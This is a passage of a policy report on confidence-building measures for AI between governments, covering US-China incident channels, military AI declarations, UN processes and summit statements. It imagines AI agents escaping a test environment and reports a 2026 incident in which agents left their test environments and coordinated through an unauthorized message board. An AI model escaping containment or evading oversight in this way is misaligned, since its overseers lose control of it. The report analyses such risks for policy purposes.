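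Suppose the message arrives anyway. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. The Americans could make it more credible by including the agents' network addresses, when they left the test environment and how to block them. The Chinese could check these details against their own records and use them to stop the intrusion. But they might also reveal how capable the model was or how the laboratory protected its systems. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that does not expose sensitive details. The two sides would need to have agreed on what to include before the agents escaped.

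The final problem is that the United States has not publicly promised to shut down the agents, and China has not publicly promised to wait a few hours before retaliating. If China began disconnecting American servers to protect its hospitals, American companies might see that as a counterattack.

The incident would be even harder to handle if Chinese officials noticed it first. They would want to ask Washington whether the intrusion was deliberate. Bessent described a way to report an incident but did not say whether a government could also use the channel to ask about one. The crisis hotline in the OpenAI–Berkeley catalog is meant for such questions, so if the channel only carries warnings, the two governments would have adopted incident sharing more fully than the hotline.

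### Earlier hotlines that went unanswered

The most common doubt about the channel is that calls will go unanswered. In April 1998, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Chinese Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, the first crisis line between the two capitals, according to War on the Rocks. Calls from Washington went unanswered a year later, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan.

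A second line, the Defense Telephone Link, followed in 2008. China did not use it when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 or during the balloon incident of 2023. By comparison, Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times after the Cuban missile crisis. The US–China lines had equipment, so the missing details that hold back the AI channel cannot explain their failures.

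Crisis Group, which studies conflict prevention, concludes that the two countries' crisis mechanisms have contributed to stability but that both sides have implemented them imperfectly. It attributes part of the difficulty to unequal interests in reducing risk. A Chinese commentary in China-US Focus similarly argues that the United States emphasizes managing a crisis after it begins, while China wants the United States to avoid provoking one. A government that holds this view may think that answering the telephone makes American military activity near its coast safer and therefore easier to continue, and refusing the call also expresses anger.

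Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's CISS thinks an AI channel could avoid this problem. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to build strategic trust first, only to acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities". Designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would then help them establish the facts early. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group considered the New York meeting a success because the dialogue would continue, but said substance would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust.

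Sun's argument is convincing for accidents that threaten both countries. If criminals steal a model that can attack power grids, neither government gains by ignoring the other's warning, and China's emergency plan suggests that it takes such events seriously. By contrast, the earlier calls failed after Belgrade, Hainan and the balloon, when each government had reason to blame the other and staying silent was politically useful.

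An AI incident could begin as a shared danger and turn into a dispute within hours, as in the hypothetical case of the Shanghai hospitals. At least the officials at each end of the channel would then need to trust each other, and regular contact is the most practical way to build that trust. Kelly and colleagues call in their title for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and IAPS proposes a standing dialogue informed by the two militaries' maritime consultations. IAPS argues that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them.

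Manoj Harjani of RSIS agrees that a notification mechanism is a CBM both countries could easily adopt, but he doubts whether they will use it effectively. They could easily find out by sending a monthly test message about a minor or invented incident, when neither government has anything to hide. The tests would show whether the right people answer, how long a technical translation takes and which details each side is willing to share.

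## The military AI declarations

Dozens of other states took positions on military AI between 2023 and 2026, mostly by signing declarations. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, where companies, researchers and campaigners take part alongside governments. The United States wrote a Political Declaration, and the states that endorsed it met in private. At the United Nations, the General Assembly passed resolutions on military AI, while the members of a weapons treaty debated autonomous weapons in Geneva.

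The military AI declarations mainly concern item 10 of the twelve measures, principles for military AI, and none is legally binding. Some also mention exercises, crisis communication or incident reports. There is much less evidence about governments' actions after signing than about the texts themselves.

### The REAIM summits

The first summit was in The Hague on February 15 and 16, 2023, with about 2,000 participants. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, 57 states agreed to its Call to Action, including the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. A later Reuters report published in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, implies that China did not sign in The Hague, but it seems to conflate the first two summits.

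The REAIM Call to Action (2023) is general, and a government could sign it without slowing any of its programs. Its supporters promised to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with military AI, and they stressed human oversight. They also favored exchanging good practices so that states would better understand one another's national policies, which is the purpose of a CBM, although the term does not appear. They warned that adopting AI too early may cause harm and that adopting it too late may leave a military at a disadvantage.

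The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. South Korea's foreign ministry counted 61 endorsers, including the United States, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). A Chinese delegation joined the ministers' discussion, but China did not endorse the text. Dutch defense minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that the first summit had been more about shared understanding and that governments were now moving "more towards action", as Swissinfo reported.

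The Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is the first of the summit texts to name confidence-building measures. It encourages states to develop them, along with information exchanges and legal reviews of weapons, but does not describe any particular measure. It also calls for human judgment and control over the use of force and for human control in nuclear decisions. It stresses that work on responsible AI should not hamper innovation, which protects military research.

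The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. In "Pathways to Action", REAIM (2026) invited states to take four kinds of voluntary confidence-building measures:

- Information: share national policies, oversight arrangements and methods for assessing risks and reviewing the legality of weapons.
- Joint activities: hold seminars, workshops and table-top exercises, and exchange lessons learned.
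- Visits: explore visits or exchanges involving military facilities or centers of excellence.
- Crisis communication: consider arrangements that would reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

This brings the text close to the catalogs, but its wording commits governments to little. States would "explore" visits and "consider" crisis communication, and would share information and arrange visits only where consistent with national security. The recommendations for each state's own armed forces are more definite. They include conducting legal reviews, keeping records with a mechanism for incident reporting, and naming an official responsible for AI policy in each relevant department.

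Thirty-five of the 85 states at the REAIM summit signed the A Coruña Declaration, according to Dawn. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reported 40 signatories three weeks later, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, eventually reached 45. The United States and China are not on that list.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
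|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states | 57 | 61 | 35 at the summit, 45 later |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Confidence-building | Exchange of good practices, without the term | Named in general terms | Four kinds of measure |
| Human role | Responsibility and oversight | Judgment and control over the use of force; control in nuclear decisions | Judgment, with involvement that depends on context |

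As the table shows, the texts became more detailed about confidence-building but not steadily stricter about human control. In A Coruña, governments agreed that AI systems that advise commanders should support human judgment and not replace it. They let the "nature and degree" of human involvement depend on the operation, the technology and the operator's fatigue. The text does not mention nuclear weapons or use the phrase "human control".

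Governments also did not adopt some of the advice they had commissioned. The first summit set up an independent Global Commission on REAIM, which published five core recommendations in September 2025. RSIS finds only two of them in Pathways to Action. The missing three are a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launches, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS attributes the absence of the last two to the cost of running new international bodies. A permanent forum would have given the REAIM states something like the regular official dialogue in the catalogs, but the summit ended with no indication that there would be another.

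### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in February 2023. Vergun (2023) reported for the US Defense Department, in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, that 47 states had endorsed it by November. In March 2024 the total was 54, including the United States, and many were American allies or partners. The South China Morning Post noted China's absence. China had proposed its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

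The declaration contains ten measures. At their first plenary, endorsers set up three working groups, which divided nine of the measures among them, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

| Working group | Leads | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Define what each system is for, test it rigorously, and build in safeguards such as a way to shut it down |
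| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Train personnel, keep documentation that auditors can check, and take appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Review the legality of weapons, involve senior officials, and reduce unintended bias |

The remaining measure is for armed forces to adopt and carry out principles of this kind. All ten measures concern how a military manages its own systems, but they could still reassure other states. A government has less reason to fear an accident if it knows that its neighbor tests its drones and can switch them off. But the neighbor has to offer some evidence of this, and exchanges among endorsers were the most likely place to do so.

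The plenary took place near Washington on March 19 and 20, 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Forty-six of the governments had endorsed the declaration, and the other 14 came as observers. The Pentagon's Matthew Kuan Johnson showed delegates an online toolkit his office had built to help officials apply American AI principles. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The full group planned to meet again in 2025.

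That week, four researchers from OpenAI and Berkeley proposed a more ambitious exchange, in which endorsers would share what they learn from red teaming and evaluating AI models (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*). Such results show how a model behaves while revealing relatively little about how its developer built it. After an accident, a military that had already disclosed a weakness would also be more believable if it blamed a malfunction. Shoker and colleagues acknowledged that even allies hesitate to exchange information about military technology. There is no public sign that the endorsers adopted the proposal.

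A UN Web TV summary of a side event describes expert exchanges and training among the endorsers. But the declaration's standing under the Trump administration is unclear. As far as is known, the administration has not publicly withdrawn from it or reaffirmed it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026) described the declaration's capacity-building work as "previously done" and suggested that REAIM take over some of it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, was well placed to know. Published accounts do not mention a second plenary.

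The endorsers' dialogue reached "working" on the five-level scale in 2024, when it had working groups with named leaders and a plan to reconvene. By December 2026 it was probably no longer at that level, although the principles still counted as "stated". The declaration relied on American expertise and diplomacy, which nobody seems to have replaced.

### The General Assembly resolutions on military AI

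The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the United Nations, where all member states could take part. Their first resolution, which the General Assembly adopted by a large majority on December 24, 2024, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Thirty-one states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the same year. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons.

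In his June 2025 report, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged states to consider CBMs for AI at the regional and subregional levels and recommended a dedicated process for military AI that would include every state. The General Assembly adopted a second resolution on December 1, 2025, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026 but did not create the process Guterres had recommended.

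The United States had been the main sponsor of voluntary rules for military AI in 2023 and 2024, but by the end of 2025 it had voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China either voted in favor or did not vote. The resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting.

In October 2026 the United Nations was launching another initiative on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UN resolutions so far have mostly called for governments to exchange views, which is itself a modest confidence-building measure, but they have not committed governments to disclose anything about their forces.

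### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Once activated, autonomous weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A formal group of experts from states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has discussed them since 2017. A treaty banning some of these weapons would be arms control, not a confidence-building measure. The CCW talks are still relevant here because governments use both them and the talks on the military AI declarations to argue over what human control means.

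In 2025 most states in the expert group accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan held that the laws of war already implicitly require such control, while the United States saw it as useful guidance for complying with the law. The A Coruña text, in which human involvement varies by context, is closer to the American position.

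General Assembly votes show broad support for further rules. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, 6 voted against and 7 abstained. The United States, which had supported the previous year's resolution, voted against this one, and China abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change in the US vote partly to the new administration and greater international tension, and partly to objections to the text. On October 29, 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

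The convention's members had to decide in November 2026 what would follow the expert group, whose mandate was ending. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiating a treaty protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, a single government could block the proposal.

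Supporters of a treaty gave way step by step on the last night of the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both had been removed. On November 21 the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

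Løvold, who favors a treaty, considers this a failure and thinks supporters will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. A diplomat quoted by Geo News was more hopeful because a binding protocol remained possible and the deadline was short. The decision gives states a date for producing a text, which the General Assembly resolutions on military AI do not. But Russia and the United States can still veto any version, so a voluntary instrument seems more likely than a binding one.

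### What governments did after signing

The clearest results of the declarations were meetings and further texts. The Hague summit led to the Global Commission and its report. UNIDIR designed and ran regional consultations for REAIM in 2025 (UNIDIR, 2026). The summit's founders also sponsored both UN resolutions. The Political Declaration led to a plenary, three working groups and a presentation of the Pentagon's toolkit. These efforts let governments share their practices and brought in governments with little experience of military AI.

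Changes inside armed forces are harder to find. The Call to Action invited states to write national policies, and the later texts repeated the request. Many states have such policies, but no government appears to have publicly described one as the result of its signature. The American endorsement recorded an existing policy, since the Pentagon had adopted its AI principles during Trump's first term, before there was a declaration. The United States then used those principles as a model for other states.

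Legal reviews are also hard to attribute to the declarations, because many states already reviewed new weapons before 2023 under treaty obligations or national rules. As of December 5, 2026, no government was publicly known to have begun reviews after signing, or to have cited REAIM when it published its review procedure.

The same is true of the more demanding measures in Pathways to Action. Ten months after the summit, the document's signatories were not known to have set up any table-top exercises, facility visits or crisis lines because of it. Militaries may hold such events in private, and ten months is a short time to organize a new one. But exercises meant to build confidence are usually easy to announce, so the lack of announcements is some evidence that none took place. These measures are rated "stated" among the 45 signatories because no public evidence supports a higher rating.

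Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "chasm" between principles and practice. She says it exists because AI is a broad and changing category, militaries keep their systems secret, some talks keep returning to definitions, and governments fear that restraint would leave them behind less scrupulous rivals.

She suggests the European Union's 2024 AI Act, a law on civilian AI, as a model. She argues that military talks should likewise focus on specific risks, involve companies and researchers, and invest in an oversight body that collects information. Governments followed part of this advice in A Coruña, where they recommended risk assessments before deployment and closer work with industry, but they did not create an oversight body. The comparison is limited because EU institutions can enforce their laws, while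 the REAIM states have no shared authority over one another's armed forces. An oversight body that could only request information would depend on states being willing to share it, which they have not been so far.

### Whether voluntary texts shape norms

Like the Biden–Xi statement, these texts may matter even if they don't change policy immediately, because repeated statements can make some conduct seem normal and other conduct hard to defend. RSIS (2025) saw this potential in the Blueprint's passages on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. Horowitz and Kahn value REAIM for connecting UN diplomats, who tend to focus on restrictions, with militaries that want to know how to use AI safely.

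The texts offer some support for this view. The principle of human responsibility that the CCW experts accepted in 2019 appears again in the Blueprint and in Pathways to Action, and the subject went from one summit with 57 signatories to a UN resolution with 167 votes in favor. Diplomats evidently build on earlier wording, but it is unclear whether officers and weapons designers do. The published accounts describe no general who cited a declaration when rejecting a system and no government that used one to criticize another state's conduct.

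American policy is the biggest problem for the argument about norms. The United States signed in The Hague and Seoul and wrote its own declaration, but a change of president was enough to turn it from the leading advocate into an opponent at the UN. Shoker and colleagues point out that because CBMs have no legal force, states can easily join them and can also withdraw in protest. A norm could survive the loss of one sponsor if other states kept acting on it, but there is little evidence that they have done so.

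### Why fewer states signed in A Coruña

Fewer governments may have signed because the text had become too specific. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Her account fits UNIDIR's 2024 survey, in which delegates were less willing to accept a code of conduct than to share best practices.

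The endorsement figures support this only in part. The Blueprint was much more specific than the Call to Action, yet the number of endorsers rose from 57 to 61, although China dropped out, perhaps because of the new detail. Support then fell from 61 to 45 after the text gained its list of CBMs. But the text also lost its passage on nuclear weapons, which should have made it easier for nuclear powers to sign. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not.

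The wording of Pathways to Action does not explain the American decision very well. The United States accepted the Blueprint under Biden, but under Trump it rejected a UN resolution that was much less demanding than Pathways to Action. The American absence may have influenced other governments. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. RSIS also mentions that the summit was postponed from 2025 and that it followed weeks of tension between the United States and Europe over Greenland.

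These causes are hard to separate for Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all rely on NATO for protection against Russia. They co-sponsored the UN resolution of December 2025 even though the United States voted against it, so they were not simply following Washington. Two months later, none of them signed in A Coruña, and none appears on Spain's longer list. They may have disliked the more detailed text or wanted to avoid another disagreement with the United States during the Greenland dispute. Romania, Bulgaria and Finland, which rely on NATO for the same protection, did sign.

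The best way to test whether detail was the obstacle in A Coruña would be to offer the same states a short, general text now. If as many signed as in Seoul, the detail was probably the obstacle. The UN vote is the closest available test, and 167 states voted for the resolution, which suggests that most governments still accept general principles for military AI. But voting for a resolution is easier for a government than endorsing a list of recommendations for its own armed forces, and many of the 167 had not attended the summit.

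## Shared statements of risk at the AI summits

Between the first and fourth international summits on AI, the number of countries supporting the final text more than tripled, but nearly all of its language about danger disappeared. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Statements of risk, which fall under item 8 of the twelve measures, might have been expected to be the most widely adopted CBM for AI. Acknowledging a common danger should be easier for a government than signing principles for its armed forces, because it requires no new office and no disclosure.

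### The four texts

| Summit text | Endorsed by | United States | China | Britain | Strongest passage on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |
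| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" |

The table's first row is based on the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. For Seoul, the table uses the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The day before, the leaders of ten countries and the EU had issued a separate declaration, also without China (UK Government, 2024).

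Counts of the Paris signatories vary. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries and two organizations, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. India's list grew after its summit, from 88 countries and organizations on February 21, 2026, to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

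By these figures, only the most weakly worded statements were widely adopted. Twenty-eight countries backed the one text that mentions catastrophic harm, about half as many as the 57 that had agreed to the first REAIM summit's call for responsible military AI nine months earlier. The New Delhi Declaration has more supporters than any of the REAIM texts, but it barely mentions any danger.

The difference is partly due to who was invited. The Bletchley Declaration lists the countries represented at the meeting, so the number of names reflects whom Britain invited more than how many governments would have accepted the wording. The Paris count is a better measure of willingness because 58 of the more than 100 countries with participants there signed.

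### From catastrophic harm to access

At Bletchley, governments focused on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. They said such models could do serious damage if people misused them or if the models did not do what their developers intended. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

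The UK Government (2023) presented the Bletchley Declaration as a "world-first agreement". It is valuable as a confidence-building measure mainly because the United States and China both accepted its description of how AI could go wrong, including by accident. A government that has signed such a text has a little less excuse for treating every harmful act by a rival's AI system as an attack.

The declaration required little of governments. They resolved to keep identifying shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and support an international research network. Each government would write its own policies, and they accepted that these might differ.

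Ministers were more precise in Seoul. They recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it gave nonstate actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could deceive people, get around safeguards or copy itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone took steps to reduce them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

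Agreed thresholds would have moved governments from statements of risk toward shared definitions, which are the more demanding half of item 8. But China did not join the Seoul statement, which set out this plan. Its absence was not necessarily a protest, since Brazil and Ireland had also attended Bletchley and did not join either.

Safety was already becoming less central in Seoul, where the leaders' declaration put innovation and inclusivity beside it as related goals. In their Paris statement, governments listed access to AI, jobs, energy use and open models among their concerns. They did not mention thresholds and used the word "risks" once, in the sentence about information integrity.

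The declaration issued at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi deals with skills, affordable computing, scientific research and energy efficiency. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". One sentence seems to be a weaker version of one in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, where governments wrote that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained "important".

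The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes this as India broadening the focus from frontier risks to development. The larger group of signatories probably made some such change likely, because most countries do not build frontier models and their governments have more immediate reasons to worry about being unable to afford or use them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first when the United Nations consulted governments, companies, researchers and campaigners in 2026. Most of the other groups put safety first.

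The change of American president explains the Paris statement less well than the New Delhi declaration. EU governments were already preparing to approve the Paris text on February 4, 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump took office, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The United States then refused to sign it, but did sign the New Delhi declaration, which suited its preference for voluntary measures led by industry.

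### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

Neither government fully explained its refusal. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately give a reason. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Britain also objected that the statement had too little practical content on global governance, according to HCAMag.

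The United States seems to have objected for nearly the opposite reason. In his Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

Comparing the text Washington refused with the one it accepted a year later supports the same conclusion. In Paris, governments promised to promote coordination in international governance and reaffirmed plans for two UN bodies on AI. They also wanted to avoid concentration in the AI market, which American companies dominated. The New Delhi Declaration includes none of these points and does not contain the word "governance". In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's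 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Britain's explanation, that the Paris statement had too little practical content on governance, is harder to reconcile with its later endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration, which had even less. The Paris statement also praises the Bletchley summit, which Britain had hosted. Britain took the same position as the United States at all four summits. It may have wanted to stay close to Washington, but the pattern does not prove it.

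China's reasons must also be inferred, because China Daily (2025) reported the signature without explaining it. The statement matched Chinese policy. Beijing wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance, and the Paris text supports the two planned UN bodies. It also promises developing countries help with AI and favors open models, which Chinese companies were releasing. It requires nothing of China's developers. By signing, Beijing could also appear more cooperative than Washington without conceding anything, although no Chinese official is known to have given that as a motive.

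The shared statement obliged no government to act, but the United States evidently thought it had something to lose by endorsing a larger role for international governance.

### The International AI Safety Report

A declaration records that governments are worried but not whether they agree on what the evidence shows, so governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report to try to address this. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The report series is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared computing's best-known prize, the Turing Award.

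More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel.

Governments gave the report only limited backing. The experts had full discretion over the content, so nominating an adviser did not mean accepting the findings. This arrangement protects the report from political bargaining, but it also lets governments ignore conclusions they dislike. The figure of 29 countries is also not enough to establish whether the United States and China stand behind the report, which matters most for confidence between rivals.

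The New Delhi summit shows how easily governments can set the International AI Safety Report aside. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026) announced on February 3 that the report's findings would inform discussions at the summit. They may have, but the declaration issued later that month does not mention the report or any of the risks it covers.

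### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations created a second group of experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with a broader subject and a mandate from the General Assembly. The United Nations says the panel's 40 members come from every region of the world and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio is again a chair, with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel's preliminary report (2026) came out in July, after about three months' work.

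Much of the report is about inequality between countries. As Tanner and colleagues summarize, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It warned that clear evidence of a danger may come too late to act on.

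Bengio and Ressa chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the panel's evidence. Governments therefore received only a common description of the problem.

The panel came closest to serving the purpose of a CBM when it later reported on a real incident. In September 2026, as the General Assembly opened, it published an account of how the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face hack had left their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorized message board. This gave Chinese and American officials the same independent account of events. Because it appeared about two months after the hack, it could help people learn from the incident but would have been much too late to calm a crisis.

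### What the Global Dialogue produced

The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states. The General Assembly set up both by consensus in August 2025. The United States did not force a vote, despite its objections to global governance.

The first session took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that they included more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

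Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the meeting had called for a global governance system. The result on paper was more modest. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on September 8. In it they recorded four areas of "emerging convergence", as listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

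- AI holds great promise for development, provided governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can benefit, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
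- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the United Nations is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four areas of convergence deals with loss of control, military misunderstanding or incident warnings. They also leave aside whether AI could benefit humanity without causing catastrophic harm, the question with which Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a UN News article, had introduced the session.

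States disagree even on the third area. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, does not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars, points out this difference and finds that governments' statements offered very little on where states could work to keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The scholars thought universal access to the technology was the theme that could produce commitments.

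The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) links these results to the forum's inclusion of every country, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to move beyond the lowest common denominator. Some participants in the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize were more positive, and saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance.

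The Dialogue is nonetheless a regular official meeting, with new co-chairs and a second session set for May 3 and 4, 2027, in New York. It therefore counts as a "working" dialogue among nearly all states (item 7). The US–China dialogue did not count as "working" by December 2026. The Dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's, because its current mandate covers only one more session, while the panel has a three-year term.

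The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, a text that nearly everyone could accept, but within months they were building competing groups outside the United Nations. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project with no Western participants.

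### Whether the shared language led anywhere

One argument for the summit declarations is that governments can hardly warn each other about a danger until they agree it exists and have words for it, so Bletchley made later talks possible. The opposing view is that governments signed because signing required nothing further of them, and that the declarations recorded their attitudes without changing them.

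Later official texts offer some support for the first view. Ministers in Seoul acknowledged the work begun at Bletchley and turned its general concern about control into a list of dangerous capabilities. The Paris statement calls both earlier summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety, and *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the Paris text as building on their declarations. Governments also used the early summits to announce and connect their new AI safety institutes. But the later New Delhi declaration does not mention Bletchley.

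Diplomats often cite earlier texts out of habit, so evidence from outside the summits would count for more. The best example comes from China, where, according to participants in the discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues, the safety reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in AI law and affect how officials track risks. If so, the reports commissioned at Bletchley have given American and Chinese officials some shared vocabulary. But the participants spoke anonymously, and Chinese drafters could have taken the categories from the research literature instead.

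The Bletchley Declaration may also have helped bring about the first US–China talks on AI, which Biden and Xi agreed to hold about two weeks after both countries endorsed it. But by several accounts, the delegations in Geneva still disagreed about how seriously to take runaway AI, even though their governments had endorsed the same statement of risk.

The pattern of signatures mostly supports the skeptics. Support grew as the texts became vaguer, and the Paris statement does not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. But the United States and Britain refused to sign one of the declarations, which suggests that governments do consider what these texts might later require them to accept.

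The dangers of AI returned to the diplomatic agenda in 2026. The Bletchley Declaration may have made the subject easier to raise, but that year's incidents seem to explain the timing better. On September 23, two months after the Hugging Face hack, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel that same week. In the General Assembly's annual debate that month, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier.

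Statements of risk between the two rivals have been rated "stated" on the five-level scale since November 2023. The two governments have not taken up shared definitions, but the incident channel gives them a practical reason to write some. Loss of control, one of the triggers suggested in the Yuyuan Tantian commentary, is close to the concern that both governments endorsed at Bletchley. If their negotiators adopt a similar definition, there will be a much stronger case that the Bletchley declaration helped lead to it.

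## Testing and information sharing among AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. A year later, the two institutes were testing unreleased models together, and a wider group of governments had begun to compare how each ran the same tests. This put two of the twelve measures into practice, joint exercises (item 5) and evaluation sharing (item 6), but only among countries already on good terms. China has stayed outside the group, and American and British testers have examined Chinese models without any known Chinese government involvement.

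### The UK–US memorandum and tests before release

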